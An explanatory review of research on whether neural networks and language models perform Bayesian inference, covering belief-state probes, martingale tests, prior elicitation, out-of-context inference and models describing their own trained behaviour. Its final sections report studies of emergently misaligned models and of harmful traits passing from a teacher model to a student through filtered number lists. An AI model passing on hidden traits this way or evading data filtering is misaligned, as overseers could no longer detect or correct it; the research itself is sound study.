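Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made an early systematic comparison of trained networks with ideal Bayesian agents in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They chose ten prediction tasks, such as predicting coin tosses, and four *bandit* tasks, in which the network repeatedly picks one of two slot machines with unknown payouts. They could compute the ideal agent's behavior for all 14 tasks. Their networks were LSTMs, which read one input at a time and carry a memory state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. The ideal agent also has a memory state. It needs only the counts of heads and tails for coin tosses, and the counts of wins and losses on each machine for slot machines that either pay or don't.

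The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. To compare their memory states, Mikulik and colleagues used the idea of *simulation* from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed map turns each state of the second into a state of the first, and the states keep matching and the outputs stay the same for any inputs. They compressed the LSTM's state to as many dimensions as the ideal agent's, then trained a small network as the map in each direction and measured two errors. The *state error* is the distance between the mapped state and the other machine's actual state. The *output error* is the difference between the outputs before and after the mapping.

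The state error was low in almost all cases, but in the bandit tasks it was often no lower after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an LSTM with random weights ends up in a different internal state for every input history. That state would then effectively be a copy of the history, and a flexible map could compute the wins and losses from it.

A low output error is less likely to arise by chance. Suppose an untrained network has read six heads and four tails from the any-coin program. The map might recover both counts correctly from the network's state, and the ideal agent would then forecast heads with probability 7/12. But the network's own forecast from that state depends on its random weights, so it would usually differ. In the reverse direction, the map turns the two counts into an LSTM state, and the LSTM's output layer has to produce 7/12 from that state.

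After training, the output error was almost negligible when Mikulik and colleagues mapped the LSTM's states to the ideal agent's, but sometimes substantial when they mapped the ideal agent's states to the LSTM's. They think this is because the LSTM keeps more information than it needs. For example, the ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the LSTM may be in two different states, and a map can't send the ideal agent's single state to both.

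Even a low output error doesn't show that a network uses the counts to forecast, because a network that stored the counts but forecast well by some other method would also pass.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied transformers and hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. One of their examples is a process that prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point has to work out where in the cycle the process is. The *belief state* is the set of probabilities the reader assigns to the three positions.

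After "10", the next digit is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. After "01", it is certainly the random one. In both cases, the best forecast gives each digit a probability of 0.5. But if the next digit is 0, the one after it must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A good predictor therefore has to distinguish between some beliefs even when they give the same forecast.

In one experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a process with three hidden states, whose possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. They then fitted a linear map from 64 of the network's activations to the belief state. The map's output reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also reproduced the fractal when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which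 input, the pattern collapsed to a point.

Another process prints two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between forecasts accounted for only 31%. The network had therefore kept distinctions it didn't need to predict the next bit. For this process, the researchers could read the beliefs only from all the layers together.

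Shai and colleagues point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models produce the same strings, and they expect a network to represent beliefs about the states of the smallest one, which may differ from the states of the program somebody wrote. With the two-coin program, a network's belief that the current coin is the 0.8 one is equally a belief that a label-swapping program has not swapped the labels.

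They did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to carry out Bayesian updates. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) partly answer this question in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. Bayes' rule normally processes a string one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer's attention heads process earlier symbols in parallel. The researchers adjusted the equations for this constraint and could then predict the attention patterns and the shapes in the activations in detail.

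If a source has several separate parts, a network can save space by storing a belief about each. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes a network trained on a source with five parts, each with three states. A single belief about all the combinations needs 242 numbers, while separate beliefs need 10 in total. Over training, the network's representation approached the smaller size.

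*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found the same separation when the parts influence each other. The data came from two "agents", small automata without goals, each of which received the other's output as its input. A linear probe recovered the network's beliefs about each one almost perfectly. But the paper also proves that any process with two streams of output can be written as two such agents in a loop, so finding two separate beliefs in a network doesn't show that two agents produced its data.

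### Changing the recorded belief

Ehrlich and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one automaton with the belief from a different string. This closed about 98% of the gap between the original forecast and the Bayesian forecast for the new belief. Partial edits gave intermediate forecasts, which suggests that the network computes its forecast from the belief rather than recalling memorized pairs of beliefs and forecasts. They could not steer the forecasts this way for some of the processes they tried.

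*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on six ordinary language models. Each prompt was a series of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were new designs, so they are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. The language models' forecasts improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes on the last 5,000 letters recovered the belief state with an R² that peaked between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Replacing the belief state in the later layers at the last ten positions moved the forecast towards the one that the new belief implied. Inserting a random belief had no such effect.

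Their controls also show that a good fit can easily mislead. They gave the language models letters drawn independently of each other and tested how well a probe could recover the beliefs that the full process would imply from the last 20 letters. The probe did surprisingly well in three of the four families of processes. Activations retain recent letters anyway, and beliefs depend heavily on recent letters, so part of an R² of 0.9 may reflect only this retention. The more telling result is that the advantage of letters from the real process was larger where theory predicted it would be.

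Another difficulty is that the next forecast is a weighted sum of the belief's components, so editing one usually changes the other. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next forecast affects any later one.

Failed edits can also mislead, because an edit that damages a network's forecast may have put the network in a state it never normally reaches, even if the network uses the belief being edited. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama 3.2 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, its forecast resembled the distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations traced a curve. When the researchers moved the activations in a straight line from the 300 end towards the 700 end, the forecast reached a mean of 500, but its spread was far too wide. Moving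 them along the curve kept the spread close to what it had been.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a belief that comes closer to being about a person. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller and then sees which one the traveller preferred. From this it can gradually infer how much the traveller cares about features such as price and departure time. The paper compares two versions of Google's Gemma 2, one trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other trained on the travellers' true choices.

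| Measure | Trained on the assistant's recommendations | Trained on the travellers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that match the Bayesian assistant's | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| The same, if the assistant's formula is applied to the decoded belief | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Correct response to an edited belief (about 0.5 by chance) | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The second version carried more information about the traveller than it used. A probe could read the preferences fairly well, and applying the assistant's formula to them gave better recommendations than the model's own, but editing them had hardly any effect. Even in the first version, the belief could be decoded from upper layers where edits had no effect. Editing one position in one layer also had no effect, and Tsvilodub and colleagues had to edit 33 positions across eight layers to change the recommendations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, a benchmark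 from 2026, has similar requirements. A proposed internal state must predict transitions on new strings, have a specific effect when edited, and compare favourably with an untrained transformer.

### Where the prior is

All these records concern the current input, whether that is a coin, a position in a cycle or a traveller. The prior that Tsvilodub and colleagues describe injecting is the belief after four rounds, which serves as the prior for the fifth. It differs from the prior that comes from training, which is in place before the first round.

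This prior can be invisible in a network's states. After six heads and four tails, a network trained on the two-coin program and one trained on the any-coin program could store the same record of the counts. Their forecasts would still be 0.765 and 0.583, respectively, because their weights turn the counts into forecasts differently. A map from states to counts would work equally well for both networks and would not show which program had trained which.

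Researchers have seldom found such a prior over tasks in a network's weights. As a partial exception, Gibson and colleagues traced tables of listed chains in their small transformers, but these tables show which tasks a network has stored, not the probability it assigns to each.

Balcells and colleagues distinguish two things a language model has to infer from the letters in their data: which process is producing them, and what state that process is in. They probe only for the second, at a stage when they think the first is largely settled. Shai and colleagues suggest that the different users represented in training text are like separate processes, so a language model would have to identify the user as well as the user's current state. Neither team tested this. A record of the user would describe whoever wrote the current text, not the engineers who assembled the training data, whose choices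 are the same for every input.

### Recovering an environment from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, need no access to activations. They consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input and acts in an environment with finitely many states. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They prove that its choices then determine every transition probability P of the environment, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state, with an error of at most

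√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot can pull a lever that opens a gate 30% of the time. Its goal is either to press a green button and then see the gate open at most 20 times in 100 pulls, or to press a red button and then see it open more than 20 times. A competent robot presses red. If the test is repeated with higher thresholds, the robot switches to green at around 30, which reveals the gate's probability. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7 percentage points for n = 101 and 0.7 points for n = 10,001.

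In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals. The theorem does not extend to agents that are good only at goals one step ahead, because Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to some environments that agents see only in part. If all states look the same, however, the best choices may not depend on the transition probabilities, and then nobody can recover the probabilities from those choices.

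Richens and colleagues stress that they prove a model of the environment is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent plans with it. The model also does not describe whoever chose the goals, because the agent is given each goal and has to do well on all of them, however often each is requested. One owner might mostly send her robot to repair machines, and another might mostly send his to deliver parcels. If both robots are competent at every goal, their choices can be identical, and the procedure would recover the same model of the environment from each.

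People can be part of the environment. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a maintenance robot must either fix a machine or find an engineer and tell her that it is broken. To choose well, the robot needs to consider how likely it is to find her. If later subgoals depended on how she responds, the theorem would also cover the probabilities of her responses. But the robot could get all of these probabilities right without any record of why someone wanted the machine fixed.

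## Tests of Bayesian inference and of learned priors in large language models

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal found in *In-Context Learning and Bayesian Inference* that high-capacity transformers come close to the Bayesian predictor where researchers can compute it, even when the tasks mix several families of functions. The process that generates a language model's training text is unknown, so nobody can compute the ideal forecast of the next word. Researchers instead test whether a language model's forecasts are consistent with one another in the way a Bayesian predictor's must be, and try to infer which prior they imply.

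### A hidden concept shared by the examples

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed how in-context learning could arise from training on ordinary text. In their example, a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", and GPT-3 continues with "Polish", although nobody trained it to learn from lists of examples. On their account, each document has a hidden *concept*, such as a short biography's usual order of name, nationality and occupation. A model must infer this concept to predict the rest of the document. It does the same with a prompt, averaging over possible concepts as the Bayesian predictor averages over coins.

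But a prompt joins examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. Biographies don't go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so each join can count as evidence against the concept that the examples share. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference still succeeds if an example provides more evidence for the shared concept, on average, than a join can provide against it. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 bits and each join favours the rival by at most 2. Ten examples and their joins together then favour the right concept by about 10 bits, or odds of about a thousand to one. Longer examples make the proof's condition easier to meet because they provide more evidence.

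The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that this text is drawn from a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each concept. The prompt's concept must be one of these, and odd transitions between the prompt's examples must be unlikely but possible under that concept. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not strongly favour one concept over another. Real text doesn't have such a simple structure, so the proof shows how in-context learning could arise, but not that it arose this way in GPT-3.

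Xie and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset with five concepts and about ten million symbols. Transformers and LSTMs trained on it predicted more accurately when prompts had more or longer examples. A transformer could not learn in context if its training data had only one concept or consisted of random transitions. A transformer trained on the five concepts also failed on prompts from five new ones, as one would expect of a predictor that had memorized the original five.

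Reordering the four examples in a prompt changed the transformer's accuracy by 10% to 40%. Even the ideal predictor's forecast can depend on the order of the examples, because a hidden Markov model carries its state from one example to the next. The effect of reordering therefore doesn't refute the account.

### The martingale test on a coin

If the examples are independent tosses of one coin, their order should not matter. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models for a consequence of this, the *martingale property*. Every Bayesian predictor for such tosses has this property, whatever its prior.

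After six heads in ten tosses, the any-coin predictor gives heads a probability of 7/12 on the next toss. Its forecast will then be 8/13 if that toss is a head and 7/13 if it is a tail. Averaged over its own forecast of the next toss, this gives

7/12 × 8/13 + 5/12 × 7/13 = 7/12

The same calculation works for all later tosses. Imagined tosses contain no information about the coin, so on average they should not change the forecast. Suppose a language model also starts at 7/12 (about 0.58) but would forecast 0.65 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. Its average forecast for the second toss is 0.63, although it has seen no new data. Falck and colleagues call this drift an "introspective hallucination". They test for it by having the model generate many continuations, adding each generated toss to its input, and checking whether the average forecast changes as the tosses accumulate.

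Passing the test reveals nothing about a model's prior, since the two-coin predictor and a model that always forecasts 0.5 both pass. A model that fails can't be treating the data as exchangeable, but it may still be Bayesian. A Bayesian predictor whose prior allows for alternating heads and tails will fail, because after a head it predicts a tail and then another head.

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some cases, GPT-4:

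| Data in the prompt | Generated by the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tosses of a coin with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 25 or 100 tosses | Over 25 tosses, most models pass, with GPT-4 the main exception; over 100, violations are frequent |
| 100 numbers from a normal distribution with mean −1 | 50 numbers | Clear violations in every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 invented patients, described in words, with or without a symptom and a disease | 40 patients | Violations in both models shown, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

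They also measured how much the continuations differ, which indicates how uncertain the model is about the coin. For a Bayesian predictor, four times as many observed tosses should roughly halve this spread. The spread shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to it.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in language models is not Bayesian. Their weakest evidence comes from the long coin sequences, because small errors accumulate. A model that errs on 1% of tosses has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 tosses and a 63% chance in 100. The researchers acknowledge this problem and therefore focus on short continuations. The experiments with numbers and patients are harder to dismiss, because violations appeared within 50 steps for numbers and 40 for patients.

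### Nearly Bayesian forecasts

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate the property but dispute how much this matters. Training minimizes log loss, so they measure how many bits the violations add to it. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 0.583, and a model forecasts 0.65 after reading the tosses in one order and 0.52 in another. On average, the model's expected loss is only 0.013 bits higher than the Bayesian predictor's. The mean of its two forecasts is 0.585, which would add almost no loss. Chlon and colleagues prove that the excess loss always splits into a part due to the error of the order-averaged forecast and a part due to using a single order.

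Chlon and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 tosses, the excess loss was 0.020 bits per toss for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger, once they mixed a 1% share of a uniform guess into the forecasts. But nearly all sensible methods agree after so many tosses, and the researchers acknowledge that these figures can't settle the question. After four tosses, the smaller model's order-averaged forecasts were 0.134 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed share of heads. The observed share is a weak baseline, because after four heads it gives tails a probability of zero. The comparison shows that the model avoids extreme forecasts when it has little data, which many other methods also do.

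A small excess loss is also weak evidence about which prior a model has. After eight heads in ten tosses, the two-coin predictor forecasts 0.80 and the any-coin predictor 0.75. Using the second forecast when the first is correct raises the expected loss by 0.01 bits. Even if a model's loss is within 0.02 bits of a Bayesian predictor's, it may therefore be unclear which of two very different priors describes the model better.

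Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave language models 100 coin tosses whose bias changed from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. Ordinary Bayesian counting did not fully explain the models' forecasts, but a rule that discounts old tosses fitted some of them almost perfectly. Before adding each toss to its counts of heads and tails, the rule multiplies both counts by a factor slightly below one. If this factor is 0.9, a toss ten places back counts about a third as much as the latest.

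Such a rule passes the martingale test exactly, but its forecasts depend on the order of the flips. If it starts with a count of one for each side, it gives heads a probability of 0.49 after a head and then a tail, and 0.51 after a tail and then a head. No prior over the bias of a single coin can reproduce these forecasts, although they would be sensible for a coin whose bias might change. So even a model without any drift may have no prior of the kind de Finetti's theorem describes.

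In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. A model answers the same question repeatedly, and each answer becomes part of its input. The average forecast of Llama 3.1 8B drifted over roughly the first five answers and then levelled off. Further training that rewarded agreement between early and late forecasts greatly reduced the drift. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. The average might also level off because the model copies the mix of answers already in its input.

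The stable forecast also differed from the model's usual one. Llama 3.1 answered 78% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when asked once, but only 50% when the researchers took its most frequent answer from a long sequence of answers. Starting the sequence with five independently sampled answers restored accuracy to 78%. Asking a model repeatedly can thus change the belief the researcher wants to measure.

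### Turning answers into a prior

*Iterated in-context learning* also feeds a model's answers back to it, but does so to find the model's prior. The method comes from psychology, where researchers use it with people. In each round, the model receives some data and generates a hypothesis about what produced them. A computer then draws new data from that hypothesis, and the model receives only the new data in the next round. If the model samples its hypotheses from its posterior, their distribution converges to its prior.

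Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and a model gives them prior probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In each round, a computer tosses one of the coins, and the model sees the result and names a coin, which the computer tosses in the next round. The model should name the 0.8 coin with probability 0.97 after a head and 0.69 after a tail. If the computer starts with the 0.2 coin, the chance that the model names the 0.8 coin is 75% in the first round, 87% in the second and 90% from the third onward. By then the starting coin no longer matters, so a researcher who runs many such chains can estimate the prior from the share that end on each coin.

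The method depends on the model sampling its answer from the probabilities it gives the two coins. If the model always named the more probable coin, it would name the 0.8 coin after either a head or a tail. Every chain would end at that coin, and the researcher would conclude that the model gives no probability to the other one.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, used the method on GPT-4. In one experiment, they told it the age of a randomly chosen man and asked how long he would live. For example, if they said he was 40 and GPT-4 answered 78, they would pick a random age between 1 and 78, such as 23, and ask about a man of that age. The random choice imitates meeting a man at an arbitrary point in his life. They ran 100 chains of 12 such rounds for each quantity and took the last answers as the prior.

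They report that GPT-4's priors resemble those that psychologists found in people, both for everyday quantities such as lifespans and baking times and for the strength of causes. For causes and coins, they could compare the distributions only by eye, because the human data were available only as graphs. They also checked whether the elicited prior predicts new answers. For judgements about causes that promote an effect, the predictions of a Bayesian model correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86 with the elicited prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the uniform prior, but the uniform prior had a slightly smaller typical error.

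The coin result shows how the method can mislead. In each round, GPT-4 saw ten tosses and estimated the share of heads in another hundred. The distribution of its estimates became U-shaped, with most near 0 or 1, as it does for people. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as a prior that favours very one-sided coins. But a model that simply repeated the observed share would produce the same shape, so the shape alone doesn't establish that GPT-4 has such a prior. Once ten tosses all came up heads, the repeating model would answer 100%, and every later toss in that chain would be a head. More than half of the chains would get stuck at 0 or 1 within 12 rounds.

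Zhu and Griffiths assume that in-context learning is Bayesian and cite earlier work in support. They tested GPT-4, the model that deviated most clearly from Bayesian inference in Falck and colleagues' tests on short coin sequences.

### Stated and implied priors

A simpler method is to ask the model for its prior. In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) did this for medical predictions, such as whether a person with dementia has a urinary tract infection. They asked a language model to act as an expert and estimate how strongly each measurement should affect the prediction, and with what uncertainty. Each answer gave the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for one coefficient of a linear model. They asked in 100 different wordings and combined the answers into a single prior.

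They then estimated the prior behind the model's own predictions. They asked GPT-3.5 to behave like a linear model and predict outcomes for 25 invented patients, without showing it any real cases. The coefficients that best fit these predictions count as one draw from the implied prior, and the researchers collected many draws by changing the patients and the wording. They compared the stated and implied priors with a statistic that is 0 if two distributions are identical and at most 1:

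| Prediction | Distance between stated and implied prior |
|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |
| Progression of diabetes | 0.38 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Underactive thyroid | 0.15 |

The implied coefficients were often close to zero, as if GPT-3.5 had little information about which measurements matter. The stated ones were more informative. Capstick and colleagues suspect that the model has relevant knowledge but fails to use it when it predicts. Their results with the infection data support this. These data are private, so the language models can't have memorized them. Linear models that started from the stated priors still needed fewer labelled cases than one that started from an uninformative prior, and reached the same accuracy more than six months earlier in the study.

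Capstick and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3.5 updates its implied prior by Bayes' rule. They gave it 25 real cases, estimated its new implied coefficients, and compared these with the posterior that Bayes' rule gives when the earlier coefficients are used as the prior. The new coefficients agreed with this posterior for diabetes but not for heart disease. For breast cancer and thyroid disease, GPT-3.5 no longer behaved like a linear model once given real cases, so the comparison would have meant little.

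If a model's forecasts fail such coherence tests, no single prior can account for all of them, and different methods may elicit different priors. An elicited prior then summarizes how the model answers one type of question. It can still be useful if it predicts either real outcomes or the model's answers to new questions, but success at one doesn't guarantee success at the other. For example, GPT-3.5's stated priors helped to predict infections but were a poor guide to its own predictions.

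### The world, the writers and the developers

An elicited prior might reflect the world, how people write about it, or further training after a model has learned to predict text. None of these studies separates all three, but some of their results help distinguish two of them.

Coin flips can help test whether a language model has learned how the world behaves or how people write about it, because real coins land heads about half the time. Gupta and colleagues asked language models to complete sentences such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", in 50 wordings. Every model favoured heads, probably because the word is more common in text. Some models split "tails" into two tokens, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its rarity in the data. The models' prior for the next word thus seems to reflect how people write about coins better than how coins land.

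Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after *instruction tuning*, which further trains a model to follow users' requests. Their prompts stated how often a coin lands heads. Before tuning, the models gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, mostly regardless of the stated frequency. After tuning, the stated frequency affected their answers more, especially when the coin always or never landed heads, but the models still had the bias towards heads that they had learned from text.

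Instruction tuning may also make forecasts less coherent. In Falck and colleagues' coin experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned, did worse than the larger GPT-3. The researchers suggest tuning as a reason, though the models also differ in other ways. Zhu and Griffiths elicited priors only from tuned models, as did Capstick and colleagues, so their results can't show how much of a prior comes from tuning.

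The infection data show that a model's stated prior can match the world, but they don't show how the model acquired it. Doctors write about infections because they observe them, so a prior learned from accurate text would match one based on the infections themselves. The sources are easier to distinguish for events that haven't happened. Zhu and Griffiths also elicited GPT-4's priors for the dates of superhuman AI and a colony on Mars. Neither has a record of past dates, so these priors must come from what people have written, from later training, or from the model's own extrapolation.

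Poems would allow a fuller test, because people quote and discuss some of them far more than others. A researcher could elicit a prior over poem lengths from the same model before and after tuning, and compare it with the lengths of all poems in a large library and of those mentioned in the training text. A prior that matched the mentioned poems but not the library would suggest that it came from the writers of that text, and a change after tuning would suggest that the developers had influenced it. But tuning might also make a model give its most probable answer more often instead of sampling. The elicited prior would then change even if what the model had learned about poems had not, so the researcher would first have to check how each version generates its answers.

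## Whether models can say what generated their training data

Researchers can infer a prior from a language model's answers even if the model could not describe that prior. A correct description would be more explicit knowledge, provided the model inferred it from examples that never state it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do this. They wanted to know whether a model could piece together a dangerous fact that its developers had removed from the training text.

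### Facts that no single example contains

In one test, Treutlein and colleagues gave made-up names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Paris, for example, became City 50337. For each city, they generated thousands of questions and answers about its distance and direction from other cities. Most of these other cities were known ones at least 2,000 km away, and the distances contained random errors of up to 200 km. A single distance only places a city on a ring around another one, so the model had to combine many examples. The researchers then *fine-tuned* GPT-3.5, or continued its training, on these examples. They asked it which city each name stood for, with no examples in the input and no chance to reason in writing first.

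GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. When asked which of five foods people commonly eat there, it gave the right one a probability of 57%, although the other four came from nearby countries and no training example mentioned food. A model might say "Paris" for any unknown city, so the researchers also checked the other made-up names, and GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for those much less often.

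They ran four more tests on the same plan:

| Test | One training example | What the models could state | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | One toss of a named coin | Which side the coin favours | GPT-3.5 could not tell biased coins from fair ones |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | GPT-3.5 defined x − 1 correctly about 65% of the time | It never managed x + 5, and often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3 |
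| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions were in use, more often than the baseline | Low success rates overall |
| Parity | Whether a sum of four to six named variables is odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right value of a variable (0 or 1) a probability of 80% | Guessing would already give 50% |

The models seem to have worked out the hidden facts during fine-tuning rather than while answering. GPT-3.5 learned almost nothing about the cities, coins or parity variables when it was given up to 200 of the same examples in its input instead of being fine-tuned on them. However, Treutlein and colleagues chose the tests to suit fine-tuning and did not let the model reason about the examples in its input.

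The coin test shows how much evidence a model can pool. Distinguishing a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% reliability takes at least 122 tosses, and each example reports only one. When the researchers asked which of the two values was right, every model preferred 0.8, but those trained on a 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could identify the coin used in training from the strength of this preference for 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models, but not from the preferred answer, which was always the same.

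The models' forecasts were too extreme. For the coin that lands heads with probability 0.8, they gave heads a probability of about 0.97. That forecast has an expected loss of 1.05 bits per toss, worse than the 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5. Treutlein and colleagues don't know the cause, but suspect either the models' earlier tuning or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The extreme forecasts also make the stated biases harder to interpret, since a model might be describing the coin or its own forecasts. When the researchers scored the models' free-form answers against their forecasts instead of the true biases, GPT-4 did better and GPT-3.5 did worse, so the results don't show which one the models were describing.

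In most of these tests, the hidden fact concerns one named thing, such as a city or a coin. The mixture-of-functions test comes closer to testing whether a model can describe a task distribution. For each training example, the program picks one of two functions, such as x − 1 and 3x, and nothing in the example indicates that there are two. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, so its predictions reflected the right mixture, but it was poor at picking the two functions from a list of five.

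GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tests run on both. In three of them it was no better at the training task, so its advantage was in using or stating what it had learned. Llama 3, the only other model tested, also learned the parity variables, but its smaller version was better than the larger one at stating them. These models are several generations old, so their success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

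### Models that describe their own behaviour

Models can also describe behaviour they learned from their training data, even when nobody trained them to describe themselves. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on lottery choices that always favoured the riskier option. When asked how they decide between two lotteries, the models answered with words such as "risk-seeking", according to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that other models, which had learned to write insecure code, could state that their code was insecure.

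In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on Google's Gemma 2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They used *LoRA*, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. With the smallest possible adapter, the models described their behaviour correctly in all answers about risk and in 85% of those about insecure code. In the third experiment, a game in which the model tries to make its partner say a secret word, the models revealed the word in 66% of answers for "ring" and 56% for "spring". Some questions offered only two options, such as risk or safety, which makes a high rate easier to reach than in a free description.

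Bozoukov and colleagues also replaced the adapter with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that they added to the model's activations whatever the input. The rates hardly changed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets an earlier result of this kind as a sign that the self-descriptions come at least partly from introspection. A simpler explanation is that the vector pushes the model towards everything connected with risk, so the model chooses risky lotteries and says "risk" when asked for a word, without examining its own behaviour. The vectors were also specific to their subject. Those from the risk experiment produced correct answers about insecure code only about 20% of the time.

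*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make decisions using randomly generated weights for the attributes of each option. The models then reported the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. This result is harder to explain as a general push towards one idea, which would be unlikely to produce a correct set of weights.

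Models' self-descriptions can also change as later training changes the models. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on narrow data that make a model harmful in general, and then on data that reverse the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than before it or after the second. Still, *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such self-knowledge unreliable unless models receive training for it, and trains adapters for that purpose.

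In one question, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that "we" have fine-tuned it to choose between lotteries in a particular way and ask it to guess which way. This is almost a question about the designer. A model that answers correctly has identified a choice the researchers made when they built the dataset, though not their reason for it, which was to study self-description.

Models can also learn how much to rely on a source. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments where some sources agreed with a model's other training examples and some contradicted them. The model learned more of what the sources that agreed stated. A source's reliability can therefore affect what a model learns, whether or not the model can identify which sources it relies on.

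### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A model can acquire a trait from the source of its training data even when no one can find the trait in the data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025; full paper in *Nature*, April 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After discarding any output that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student's preference for owls rose substantially. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Traits could also pass through computer code and written mathematical reasoning.

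The effect depends on the teacher and student having the same base model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not one based on Qwen 2.5. The only pair of different models that passed on traits was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably came from the same earlier version.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why the starting point matters. The model prints u + v, and its preference for owls equals u. Both weights start at 0. The teacher is a copy with u raised to 1, so it prints 1. A student that also starts with both weights at 0 learns to print 1 by raising each to 0.5, because both affect the output equally. This raises its preference for owls to 0.5, although it was trained only on numbers. A student that starts with u = 0 and v = 1 already prints 1, so the same training changes neither weight and its preference for owls stays at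 0.

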